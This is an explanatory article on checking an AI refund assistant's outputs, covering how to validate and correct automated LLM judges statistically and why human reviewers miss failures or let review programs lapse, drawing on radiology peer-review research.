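Suppose the shop wants a judge that spots wrong refund decisions, which occur in 5% of conversations. On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar advise building a separate judge for each kind of failure, and say the most common mistake is asking one judge to catch too many kinds. They also advise showing the judge only the parts of the trace it needs, which here would include the order record and the customer's first request.

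The engineers then divide their labeled conversations into three sets. With 200 labels, half of them failures, the split could be:

| Set | Conversations | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 40 | Examples that can go into the judge's prompt |
| Development | 80 | Repeated comparisons with people's labels while the engineers improve the prompt |
| Test | 80 | One final check |

Each time the engineers change the prompt in response to the development set, they fit the judge more closely to those 80 conversations. After many rounds it may do well on them and badly on new ones, so the test set has to stay untouched. If the engineers revise the judge after seeing the test result, the test conversations become development data and the engineers need a new test set.

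The reviewers would need about 17 weeks to find 100 failures by random sampling, so they will have to search for them. The search can bias the test. If most of the failures come from customer complaints, they are probably the more obvious ones, and the judge will catch a larger share of them than of the failures in ordinary traffic.

### Two rates instead of one

Suppose the test set contains 40 failures and 40 good conversations. The judge flags 32 of the failures and passes 38 of the good ones, so its true positive rate is 0.80 and its true negative rate is 0.95. If those rates hold for all of the week's 5,000 conversations, the results are roughly:

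| | Judge flags | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| 250 failures | 200 | 50 |
| 4,750 good conversations | 238 | 4,512 |

The judge flags 8.75% of conversations, although only 5% are failures, and 54% of its flags are false. Good conversations outnumber failures by 19 to one, so even with a 5% false-alarm rate, the judge raises more false flags than correct ones.

Raw agreement hides this. It is 94.25%, slightly below the 95% that a judge would get by passing everything.

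The judge is still useful for finding failures. If the reviewers read 120 flagged conversations, they would find about 55 failures, compared with six in a random 120. But reading every flagged conversation would take 29 hours and leave 50 failures among the conversations the judge passed.

### Correcting the failure rate

The flagged share is made up of the failures the judge catches and the good conversations it flags by mistake. If r is the true failure rate, then

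flagged share = TPR × r + (1 − TNR) × (1 − r)

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. Solving for r gives

r = (flagged share + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375/0.75, or 5%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for automated judges.

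The error in the uncorrected figure varies with the true failure rate. With the shop's judge, the flagged share is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above. The flagged share also understates changes in the failure rate. If the failure rate doubled from 5% to 10%, the flagged share would rise only from 8.75% to 12.5%.

The correction is only as good as the two rates, and the shop has estimated each from 40 conversations. The 95% Wilson interval is roughly 65% to 90% for the true positive rate and 83% to 99% for the true negative rate. Even a small error in the latter has a large effect:

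| True negative rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | 2.4% |
| 0.95 | 5.0% |
| 0.97 | 7.5% |

The true positive rate matters much less here. Changing it from 0.70 to 0.90 moves the corrected failure rate only from 5.8% to 4.4%.

Lee and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty in both rates in the confidence interval. If n is the number of conversations the judge has labeled, m₁ the number of failures in the test set and m₀ the number of good conversations in it, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

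[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + r² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

where f is the flagged share. For the shop, this gives a margin of error of 8.7 percentage points, so the failure rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 14%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 40 good conversations. Labeling 70 good conversations and ten failures instead would reduce the margin to just under seven points. This would leave too few failures to measure the true positive rate well, so the best test set for estimating a failure rate is a poor one for finding out what the judge misses.

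A small denominator magnifies every error. If both rates were 0.60, the denominator would be 0.20, and a one-point error in the flagged share would become a five-point error in the corrected rate.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a model's judgments of whether 65,704 pairs of items from peer reviews were similar. In a human-labeled set, the model had correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To calculate confidence intervals, the researchers redrew both rates and the sample of papers 10,000 times. When the share of pairs the model labeled similar was below its 3.2% false-alarm rate, the formula gave a negative result, which they recorded as zero. They acknowledge that the method assumes the same two rates for all the pairs.

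### When reading is better than correcting

Labeling a random sample of 120 conversations by hand, with no automated judge, gives an estimate with a margin of error of 3.9 points, less than half that of the corrected estimate, which used 80 labels and 5,000 automated judgments. The 40 extra labels are not the main reason for the difference. With the shop's judge, the corrected estimate needs about twice as many randomly sampled labels as a direct count to be equally precise.

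Lee and colleagues worked out when the judge helps. If its two rates are equal, they must be at least about 85% in the best case, when half of all outputs are failures, and about 96% when 5% are. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot replies, was accurate enough to improve on using human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

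Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a more economical way to combine a few human labels with many automated ones. It starts with the judge's failure rate on the unlabeled outputs and adds the average difference between the human and automated labels on a random sample:

estimate = judge's rate on unlabeled outputs + average of (human label − judge's label)

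where a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0. Suppose the judge flags 8.75% of the 4,880 conversations nobody has read. In the random 120, the reviewers find six failures and the judge flags 11 conversations. The average difference is (6 − 11)/120, or −4.2 points, so the estimate is 4.6%.

The estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased, but it can be less precise than the human labels alone. For the shop, the estimate's margin is 4.3 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that multiplies the judge's labels by a weight. A weight of zero removes the judge's labels from the estimate, and a weight of one gives the formula above. With the best weight, the result is never less precise than human labels alone. For the shop, that weight is about 0.44, and the margin falls to 3.2 points. The judge is then worth about 58 extra human labels a week,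 although the shop would first have to estimate the weight from its own limited data.

The two corrections need different samples. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error is the same in the labeled sample as in the other conversations. If the shop used its balanced test set, the estimate would be about 16%. The Rogan–Gladen correction works with a balanced set because it only needs the share of failures and the share of non-failures that the judge labels correctly. Lee and colleagues show that it remains valid if the failure rate changes later, as long as those two shares stay the same.

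### How much labeling a judge can save

The best possible saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's labels and the correct ones. With unlimited automated labels and the best weight, each human label is worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

ordinary labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this number can't exceed two when the judge is no more accurate at judging than the evaluated model is at its own task. No method of correcting the judge's bias can then save more than half of the human labels.

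The shop is in that position, since its assistant handles 95% of refunds correctly while its judge labels only 94.25% of conversations correctly. The correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels is about 0.58, so each human label used with the judge is worth at most 1.5 labels used without it. The same judge helps less as the assistant improves. If the engineers reduced the failure rate to 1% and the judge's two rates stayed the same, the figure would fall to 1.1.

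In experiments on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that using an automated judge rarely cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. It did so only when one of the best models judged much weaker ones. The models tested are now old, but the proof applies to any judge. However, the proof covers only the labels needed to estimate a failure rate, not the use of a judge to help reviewers find failures.

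Dorner and colleagues also show why high agreement can't guarantee a correct ranking. If a judge agrees with the correct labels on 94% of outputs, its estimate of a model's score can be up to six points too high or too low. The judge is certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 12 points. In the worst case, the ranking is exactly reversed. This happens if the judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, and every evaluated model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus others. Better models then differ from the judge more often and get lower scores.

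### What bad labels do to the result

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a judge that never makes a mistake will agree with only 90% of them. The engineers may then spend weeks changing the prompt to fix errors the judge never made, and any improvement in the score will come from the judge copying the reviewers' mistakes.

Reviewer errors do much more damage in a random sample. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations are real failures, and reviewers mislabel 10% of failures and 10% of good conversations. They correctly fail 45 conversations and wrongly fail 95. The faultless judge flags only 45 of those 140, so its measured true positive rate is 32%. With these measured rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction would change the judge's accurate failure rate of 5% to 14%, the rate the reviewers recorded.

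Mistakes that reviewers and the judge share make the judge look better than it is, and a larger test set won't reveal them. This is another reason to recheck some labels on which the reviewers and the judge agree.

### When can a judge replace a reviewer?

Even a good reviewer would not score 100% against reference labels, so a judge's score is easier to interpret beside a person's. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a test based on this comparison. It needs at least three people who label the same 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

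1. Set one person's labels aside. For each item, compare how well that person and the judge agree with the remaining people.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's share, because human labels cost more. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the result.
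4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge does at least as well as the returns specialist on 88 of 100 conversations, and she does at least as well as the judge on 92. Before the correction for several tests, the judge wins with ε at 0.15 but not at 0.10. A team should therefore choose ε before seeing the results.

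Rare failures are a bigger problem, because a judge can qualify as a replacement without catching any of them. Suppose a random sample of 100 conversations contains five failures, three reviewers label every conversation correctly, and a judge passes all 100. The judge does as well as each reviewer on 95 conversations, and with ε at 0.10 it beats all three, so it would qualify. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels, which the shop would need for a random sample.

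All three also helped write a critique of the test. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that different people often label different items, so the original test could not be used on 11 of their 20 datasets. They also object to the fixed allowance. Their alternative repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures the change in Krippendorff's alpha. By default, disagreement may rise by no more than 10%. If the reviewers agree perfectly, the allowance is therefore zero, and a judge that passes every item fails the test.

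The team tested 18 models, which passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). Using the best of five prompting methods for each model raised this to 47%, though some of the increase may be luck, since the best of five attempts tends to look good. About 100 items were often enough.

Both tests measure whether the judge reproduces what reviewers have in common. A judge that shares the reviewers' mistakes can therefore pass, and Omar and colleagues warn that a judge can also pass while disagreeing with a minority of reviewers. Their test replaces one human label per item and keeps the others, so a pass is weaker evidence for replacing every reviewer than for replacing one.

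For the shop, these tests make more sense for judging tone, which has no answer key, than for judging refund decisions. The shop can check refund decisions against the policy and the payment record, then decide how many missed failures and false alarms it can accept. A judge might be no worse than a typical reviewer and still miss too many wrong refunds.

### Why more judges don't replace human labels

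Having several models vote may not remove the need for human labels. The nine models that Kohli tested were worth only about two independent voters. On his main dataset, nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the actual panel reached 72.0%.

The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on the other two:

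| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Main dataset | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Same task, different texts | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |

However, a team can't tell which judge is best without human labels. It can't fully rely on unanimous verdicts either. On the main dataset, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of these.

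Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy and using Dawid and Skene's method. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even with access to the correct answers. Adding models with the same average correlation could not raise the panel above 2.6 effective votes. The corresponding figures for human annotators were between 4.0 and 5.8, so people were more independent of one another than the models.

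Asking the same judge repeatedly removes only its random variation. A judge that misreads a returns policy will probably misread it in most repetitions. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict on that pair, and it took 11 repetitions to recover the majority verdict with 95% probability. He chose pairs of similar quality, so verdicts may be more stable in ordinary use.

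### When to test the judge again

A test result applies to one judge, one rubric and one kind of traffic. The engineers should repeat the test if they change the judge's model or its prompt, even slightly. In Yagubyan's experiment, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases he tested, though he used only ten questions. The engineers can rerun the judge on old labeled conversations every week without anyone having to read more conversations. This would reveal a change the model's provider had made without telling them. They shouldn't use those conversations to tune the judge.

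The judge also needs to be tested again when the assistant's model changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of rates for different models can bias the comparison between them. Suppose the old and new versions of the assistant both fail 5% of the time, but the judge's true negative rate is 0.97 on the new version's more polished replies. The judge will flag 6.85% of those replies. Correcting that figure with the old rates gives 2.5%, so the new version appears to fail half as often as the old one.

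If the policy owner changes the rubric, the old test labels no longer show what the judge should do. After the manager's decision in the jacket case, for example, the reviewers have to relabel the affected test conversations before the engineers can use them again.

A change in traffic can make the measured rates wrong even if the judge and the assistant stay the same. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that estimates can become biased when a judge is more accurate on some outputs than on others. Suppose the shop's judge correctly passes 96% of good conversations in English but only 88% of those in Spanish. With 12% of conversations in Spanish, its overall true negative rate is 0.95. If that share rises to 40%, the rate falls to 0.93. If the shop still uses 0.95 in its correction, the corrected failure rate rises from 5% to 7.8% although service is no worse. Using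 separate rates for each language would prevent this.

Husain and Shankar recommend a fresh error analysis after significant changes, incidents or surges in complaints, and say that typical review cycles last two to four weeks. The shop can also use its weekly random sample to monitor the judge, provided the reviewers label the conversations before they see its verdicts. About 114 of the 120 conversations will be good, and with a true negative rate of 0.95 the judge should wrongly flag about six of them. At that rate, it would flag 12 or more good conversations by chance in only about one week in 80, but if the rate fell to 0.90, it would do so almost every other week. A fall in the true positive rate would take longer to notice, because the reviewers need almost seven weeks to find another 40 failures.

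## Why do reviewers skip items or approve without reading?

All these tests of a judge depend on reviewers having read the conversations they labeled. But people who review on top of other work often leave some reviews undone, and they may click "pass" just to clear the list. Suppose a reviewer receives 60 random conversations in a week and has no time for 15 of them. Leaving a random 15 blank makes the shop's estimate of the failure rate less precise, but it stays right on average. If she passes those 15 unread instead, a true failure rate of 5% will look like 3.75%.

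Blanks also distort the failure rate when reviewers choose which conversations to skip. Suppose a quarter of conversations are long and complicated, and 14% of these fail, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 5%, but a reviewer who skips half of the complicated ones will record 3.7%. The shop should therefore let reviewers mark a conversation as "not read" without penalty, and report the number of unread conversations beside the failure rate.

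### More conversations than reading time

tianpan.co's *The Annotation Queue Your Humans Quietly Stopped Reading*, a practitioner's blog post, describes a system that sends 800 traces a week to reviewers who have about 90 minutes for them. They grade the first three, skip a few more and close the tab. The post estimates that a trained person can carefully grade 30 to 100 traces an hour, so 800 would take between eight and 27 hours. It gives no source for these figures, and the shop's reviewers manage only 15 conversations an hour. But the same thing happens at any speed if conversations arrive faster than people can read them:

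backlog = (conversations arriving per week − conversations read per week) × weeks

If the shop's engineers send 4% of all traffic for review, 200 conversations arrive each week, but the reviewers read 120. After ten weeks, 800 are waiting. The reviewers would need almost seven weeks to clear them even if no more arrived, and the quickest way to shorten the list is to approve conversations without reading them.

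A percentage target also grows with the business. The shop's target of 2.4% of traffic is now 120 conversations. If traffic doubled, it would be 240, which would take 16 hours to read. Reading 120 would still give about the same precision, because the margin of error depends almost entirely on the number of conversations read, not on their share of the total.

The remedy is to work out the number from the hours available:

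conversations per week = (total hours − hours for other review work) × 60 / minutes per conversation

Suppose the two reviewers spend one of their eight hours a week discussing disagreements and relabeling old conversations, and each new conversation takes five minutes, including a written note. They can read 84 new conversations a week, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. The five-minute estimate should come from logged times for careful reading, not a manager's guess. When one reviewer is on vacation, the shop should halve the number of conversations. It should also discard unread conversations at the end of each week and start the next week with a new random set.

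### Failures that seldom appear

A reviewer who has enough time can still miss a failure because she has stopped expecting one. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that first measured it in visual search. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

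Earlier vigilance experiments also found that people miss rare signals, but those signals appeared only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A refund conversation does too, so the search experiments are the closer comparison.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists during their normal work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's breast screening service, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases showed cancer. Each test case went to one of fourteen radiologists. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the fourteen read all 100 test cases in a single session of about three hours.

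| | Normal work, about 1% cancers | Test session, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

All six readers in the test session found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in normal work, so at least those seven were clearly visible. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance. Besides the change in how rare cancers were, the radiologists knew that the test session was a study and that their answers would not affect any patient. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less motivated rather than more.

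If these figures applied to the shop, a reviewer who caught 88% of failures in a qualification test where half the conversations were failures might catch only 70% in ordinary traffic. The true effect may well be smaller, since the shop's failures are about five times as common as the cancers were, and checking a conversation against written criteria differs from searching an image. But failures needn't be as rare as the cancers for reviewers to miss many of them. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

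Making people slow down doesn't seem to be enough. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forced delays and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of images with frequent targets and telling people after each answer whether they were right, but this also increased false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) spread such extra targets through the work in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, as the shop would with seeded failures. In one experiment, 81 people searched displays of 12 letters for a T or an O, each appearing in 10% of the ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 more displays with known targets, people found 74.4% of the ordinary targets, up from 68.7%. False alarms did not increase, but they were so rare that a change would have been hard to detect.

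However, people improved only at finding the kinds of target they saw in the extra displays. When all the seeded targets were Ts, for example, they got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking suggested that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often. If the shop seeds only wrong refund amounts, its reviewers may get better at spotting those but not privacy breaches.

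The shop would also need more seeded failures than an audit requires. In the 81-person experiment, seeding raised the more frequently seeded letter from 10% of displays to more than a quarter. To make failures a quarter of the 60 conversations a reviewer reads each week, the shop would have to seed about 13, which would take 52 minutes of her four hours. The three a week suggested for auditing would bring the share to just under 10%. People who received feedback on the seeded displays did better overall, and Becker and colleagues recommend giving it.

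Airports already use a similar method. Security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, then notifies the screener when she finds one. The performance data are classified, so outsiders can't judge how well this works.

### Short sessions

The evidence for keeping review sessions short is weaker. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analyzed results from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a T, which appeared in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, they asked the person whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering explained the results better than the rarity of the T did in most of the statistical comparisons.

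The study doesn't justify its title. Dewis and colleagues measured mind wandering through people's own reports and didn't vary it experimentally, so they can't be sure it caused the misses. Several of the competing explanations fitted the data almost equally well, and the researchers conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect too. They also didn't compare long sessions with short ones.

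Still, splitting a reviewer's four hours into four sessions has little downside. The shop can test whether it helps by placing seeded failures at random points in each session and comparing the share she catches in the first half with the share in the second. At three failures a week, the comparison would take many months to be informative, so the shop should probably adopt short sessions without waiting for the result.

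### Scattered evidence and slow tools

Reviewers also give up when the evidence is hard to reach. If a reviewer needs 45 seconds for each conversation to look up the order and the payment record in two other programs, 60 conversations will take her 45 minutes of searching. Most of the time, the records will only confirm that the refund was correct, so she has a reason to stop looking.

In 2009 and 2010, ten radiologists at a practice in Edmonton, Canada, tried software that asked them to check a colleague's earlier report while they worked on a new scan (O’Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013, *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*). If they put a check off, the software reminded them once. After that, they had to sign in to the review program and search for the images by hand. The radiologists did 94% of their completed checks within 15 minutes of receiving them. Of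 the roughly 640 checks they hadn't finished by then, they later completed only about 100. Some of the rest were impossible because the images or the earlier report were missing, but O’Keeffe and colleagues suspect that others went undone partly because the software let radiologists delay them.

New review software can make the problem worse by adding steps. Lee, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Transitioning to Peer Learning*, report that a program introduced at a Philadelphia hospital network needed more clicks than the old one, and nine of 22 radiologists found the old one easier. The network gradually removed fields, including one for whether the reviewed doctor was a trainee, which staff could already see elsewhere on the screen, but each change had to wait for an overworked IT team. In the department described in *Peer Learning and Operationalizing During COVID-19 Pandemic and Beyond*,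 radiologists submit most cases through the voice recognition system they already use.

None of this separates the effect of slow tools from other causes, but the improvements are easy enough to make anyway. Besides putting the evidence on one screen, the shop could save unfinished reviews with a link that reopens them at the same place, and remove any field whose answers nobody uses.

### Pay and time limits

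Reviewers who earn a fixed sum for each item earn less per hour when they read carefully. Suppose a contractor earns $1 per conversation. If she takes four minutes over each one, she makes $15 an hour, and if she takes one minute, she makes $60. If she must also spend a minute writing a note for each conversation she fails, she makes $12 an hour on those she reads carefully and fails. She makes the most by passing everything unread. An hourly wage with a high quota creates similar pressure, because the reviewer has to meet the quota to keep the job.

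A time limit for each item causes a different problem. Suppose 80% of the shop's conversations take two and a half minutes to read and the rest take ten. The average is four minutes, but a four-minute limit would leave the reviewer less than halfway through every long conversation. More probably goes wrong in the long ones.

In experiments by Hosking and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, hurried readers missed many errors. Neither study compared different time limits, so they don't show how many more errors readers would have caught with a few more minutes.

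The shop should pay contractors by the hour, at the same rate for passes and fails, and set a time budget for the whole batch instead of for each conversation. A reviewer who runs out of time can then mark the remaining conversations as unread. This removes the reward for guessing, but it doesn't guarantee she will use the time to read.

### What happened in radiology

Radiology has the best measurements of how professionals check one another's work on top of their own. The most common peer review method in North America has been RADPEER, a program of the American College of Radiology (ACR). When a radiologist opens a patient's old scan to compare it with a new one, she also scores her colleague's report on the old scan. A score of 1 means she agrees with the report, and a 4 means the colleague missed something a radiologist should almost always find. By 2013, more than 10,000 radiologists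 had taken part, about a third of all radiologists in the United States.

The Edmonton practice used the same scores, in conditions that should have favored careful checking. The ten reviewers had volunteered, the software chose cases at random, and each reviewer had a target of four to ten checks per full clinic day. But they completed 1,705 of the 2,241 checks they received, leaving 24% undone. Two radiologists finished all of theirs. Four completed less than two-thirds, including one who left 74% undone, and two people accounted for 58% of the missing checks.

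An average completion rate can therefore hide one or two reviewers who have nearly stopped checking. The practice didn't record why people left checks undone, and the technical faults make it impossible to say how much was due to the radiologists. The share of checks left undone also varied by scan type, from 10% for nuclear medicine to 35% for ultrasound.

O'Keeffe and colleagues cite another program in which radiologists received monthly reports on how many of their checks they had completed. Completion rose from 42% to 76% in a year. Other changes may have contributed, and a radiologist who is reminded can still submit a score without reading the scan. But such reports take little effort to produce, and the shop could send its reviewers the same kind.

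The scores were also doubtful. The Edmonton reviewers agreed with the earlier report 99.1% of the time and found a clinically significant disagreement in only ten of the 1,705 cases. In some blinded research studies, radiologists have disagreed in 30% of cases or more. Some of the gap is expected, because those studies include more abnormal scans and cover more kinds of finding. Critics also suspect that radiologists are reluctant to mark down a colleague. A 99% agreement rate could mean either that the reports were excellent or that the reviewers were hasty or polite.

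### From scoring colleagues to peer learning

Sandborg, Hartman and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach*, summarize research in which score-based peer review led radiologists to under-report errors and offered little that they valued. It also very rarely identified radiologists who were performing poorly. Many departments have replaced it with peer learning, and many were already making the change by 2018, according to the American Roentgen Ray Society's summary *Practical Suggestions on How to Move From Peer Review to Peer Learning* (2018). In peer learning, radiologists submit instructive cases, including "great calls" such as a subtle finding that a colleague spotted. They describe the cases in words instead of scoring them, and discuss them without naming the person who made the mistake. The department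 keeps all this separate from any process that could threaten someone's job.

*Peer Learning*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a sharp rise in reporting at Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts. Jennifer Broder, who led the change, knew the old discrepancy rate of just over 1% was wrong because she could find mistakes in her own work that nobody had pointed out. *Implementation of a Peer Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review* reports a similar rise in participation at another practice.

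| Department | With scoring | With peer learning |
|---|---|---|
| Lahey Hospital (RSNA) | 64 discrepancies and no great calls in ten months | 488 discrepancies and 396 great calls in ten months |
| Philadelphia network (Lee and colleagues) | 5 significant discrepancies in a year | 270 learning opportunities and 146 great calls in a year |
| Multispecialty practice (*Implementation of a Peer Learning Program*) | 5.0 radiologists taking part in an average month | 35.2 radiologists taking part in an average month |

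The Philadelphia figures aren't a fair comparison, because the five discrepancies were only the significant ones, while the 270 learning opportunities included minor ones. The Lahey figures are more comparable and still show more than a sevenfold increase. All three departments had enthusiastic leaders and compared their own results before and after the change, so some of the improvement may have come from the attention the program received. More reports also don't prove that radiologists later made fewer mistakes.

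Sandborg and colleagues describe how Stanford's children's hospital extended the approach to other specialties. Its committees reviewed about 207 cases a year for faults in the system, while separate groups dealt with about ten concerning a person's competence or behavior. The paper reports that 99.5% of the reviews concerned the system, but its numbers give 95%. Committee members who were surveyed rated the process 4.2 out of 5 for being non-punitive, but the doctors whose cases they discussed might see it differently.

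Radiologists choose which cases to submit to peer learning, so the results can't provide an error rate, a serious drawback for anyone who wants to measure quality. The Philadelphia department chair promised staff that nobody would calculate individual error rates from the new data, which helped win their support. In the United States, facilities also need an active peer review program to get accreditation for several kinds of imaging, according to ACR's *RADPEER* support page. ACR's later *Next-Generation Peer Review with Peer Learning* announces a program that combines routine review with peer learning.

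The shop could combine them too, using its random sample to estimate the failure rate and letting any employee submit an instructive conversation for a monthly discussion.

### How far the comparison holds

Like the radiologists, the shop's reviewers have other work that feels more urgent, they rarely find a serious mistake, and nobody notices right away if they don't look. The Edmonton results suggest that a modest quota and a convenient tool won't be enough to make everyone finish.

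Reviewers at the shop will probably be less reluctant to criticize, because a failed conversation reflects on software and not on a colleague's competence. They may still hesitate if they are friendly with the engineer who wrote the assistant's instructions. The reluctance will be stronger when the shop audits the reviewers, because a specialist who has to mark another specialist's labels as errors is in much the same position as a radiologist scoring a colleague's report. The shop can make this easier by recording what caused a disagreement, such as an unclear rule, and keeping the results of individual audits out of group discussions.

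Checking an old report adds little work for a radiologist, who often needs to look at the old scan anyway. Reading an old refund conversation usually doesn't help anyone finish today's tasks, so the shop's reviewers may be even more inclined to put it off. Unlike a radiologist, the assistant also can't learn from a discussion unless an engineer changes something. Reviewers who never hear whether their notes led to a fix may reasonably wonder why they write them.

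### Warning signs

The shop's review tool can track three signs that a reviewer has stopped reading, but each can have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Time per conversation keeps falling | She has learned the task | Whether she still spends longer on long conversations |
| She passes nearly everything | Few conversations failed, or the assistant improved | Whether she catches seeded failures |
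| Her notes are empty or identical | The conversations were simple | Whether she can cite the evidence for a recent label |

Some fall in reading time is normal, as it was for the crowd workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Comparing reading time with length is a better test of whether a reviewer is skipping text. If she spends two minutes each on a 500-word conversation and a 2,000-word one, she isn't reading all of the longer one. Slow work doesn't prove attention, since Dewis and colleagues found that people whose minds had wandered took slightly longer on displays without a target.

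A high pass rate is suspicious only once a reviewer has judged enough conversations. If 5% of conversations are failures, even a perfect reviewer who checks a random 60 each week has about a 5% chance of finding none in one week and a 0.2% chance of finding none in two. If only 2% are failures, she would find none in about three weeks out of ten, so a single week without a fail would be very weak evidence that a reviewer isn't reading.

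Notes are the easiest sign to check, especially if reviewers have to enter the request date with every label. If a reviewer starts omitting dates or getting them wrong, a manager should first check how many conversations they have been assigned and how long the order records take to load.

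## Why do organizations let review lapse without deciding to end it?

Suppose the shop's reviewers read 120 conversations a week in March, 50 in June and none in September, though nobody proposed ending the reviews. The specialist had a backlog of returns in April, the engineers stopped coming to the weekly discussion in May, and by August a chart of the automated judge's scores had replaced the reviewers' report. A program can fade like this even if the reviewers read every item they have time for.

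The evidence on why review lapses is indirect. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed product teams at one point in time, but a brief search of recent computer science preprints turned up no study that followed review programs over months or years. Such studies may exist in other fields. The best recent interviews are by van der Maden and colleagues, who recruited through professional networks and acknowledge that they may have missed teams that had abandoned formal evaluation. Their participants can describe what makes review hard to sustain, and we can plausibly infer that the same difficulties end programs.

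### Results that change nothing

The 19 interviews, held between February and May 2025, revealed ten evaluation practices. Four are ways of testing a product: vibe checks, user feedback, expert review and automated tests. Three involve choosing criteria and metrics and turning improvised methods into reusable ones. The other three are organizational work, such as getting colleagues to agree on what to measure, writing methods down and arguing for evaluation to happen at all.

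Seventeen of the 19 practitioners described collecting results that they couldn't turn into improvements, which van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. Some feedback was too general. When one tester found a chatbot patronizing, the team couldn't tell whether to change the chatbot's persona, its instructions or the length of its replies. Even a precise score can have many causes, because the prompt, the retrieval system (which finds documents for the model to use) and the model all affect the answer. One participant asked her colleagues what they would do if their groundedness score, which measures how well the retrieved documents support the answers, was 0.5. The best answer she got was that they would monitor trends. When she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered.

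A manager who pays for three months of reports about the same fault and never sees a fix can reasonably conclude that the review is pointless.

From the more successful teams and related research, van der Maden and colleagues draw three strategies. The first is to plan evaluation together with the product, by asking of each component how it is likely to fail, how anyone would notice and what the team could adjust. For the refund assistant, the answers might be:

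| Component | Likely failure | What the reviewer would see | What engineers can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Asks for the order number twice | The customer had already given it | The wording of the instructions |
| Retrieval | Quotes an old return period | The assistant opened an outdated policy page | The stored pages or the search settings |
| Model | Misreads the policy | The right page, but the wrong answer | The model, or the wording of the page |
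| Refund tool | Promises a refund that never arrives | No matching payment record | The tool's code |

A reviewer who notes which row applies gives the engineers somewhere to start.

Teams can also keep a shared record of what they observe. Some teams met for half an hour a week to update their criteria, and asked experts to explain why they marked an output wrong. One team said its records had saved it weeks of work.

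The remaining strategy is to change one thing at a time and measure the effect. If the assistant tells a customer that the return period is 14 days, for example, and this is wrong, an engineer could rerun the conversation with the correct policy page supplied by hand. If the answer is now right, retrieval probably caused the mistake. But outputs vary, so one rerun isn't enough. If the mistake normally appears in 40% of reruns, there is an 8% chance of five correct answers in a row (0.6⁵) even if the change did nothing. For ten in a row, the chance is only 0.6%. Rerunning conversations is much faster than waiting for the weekly failure rate to change.

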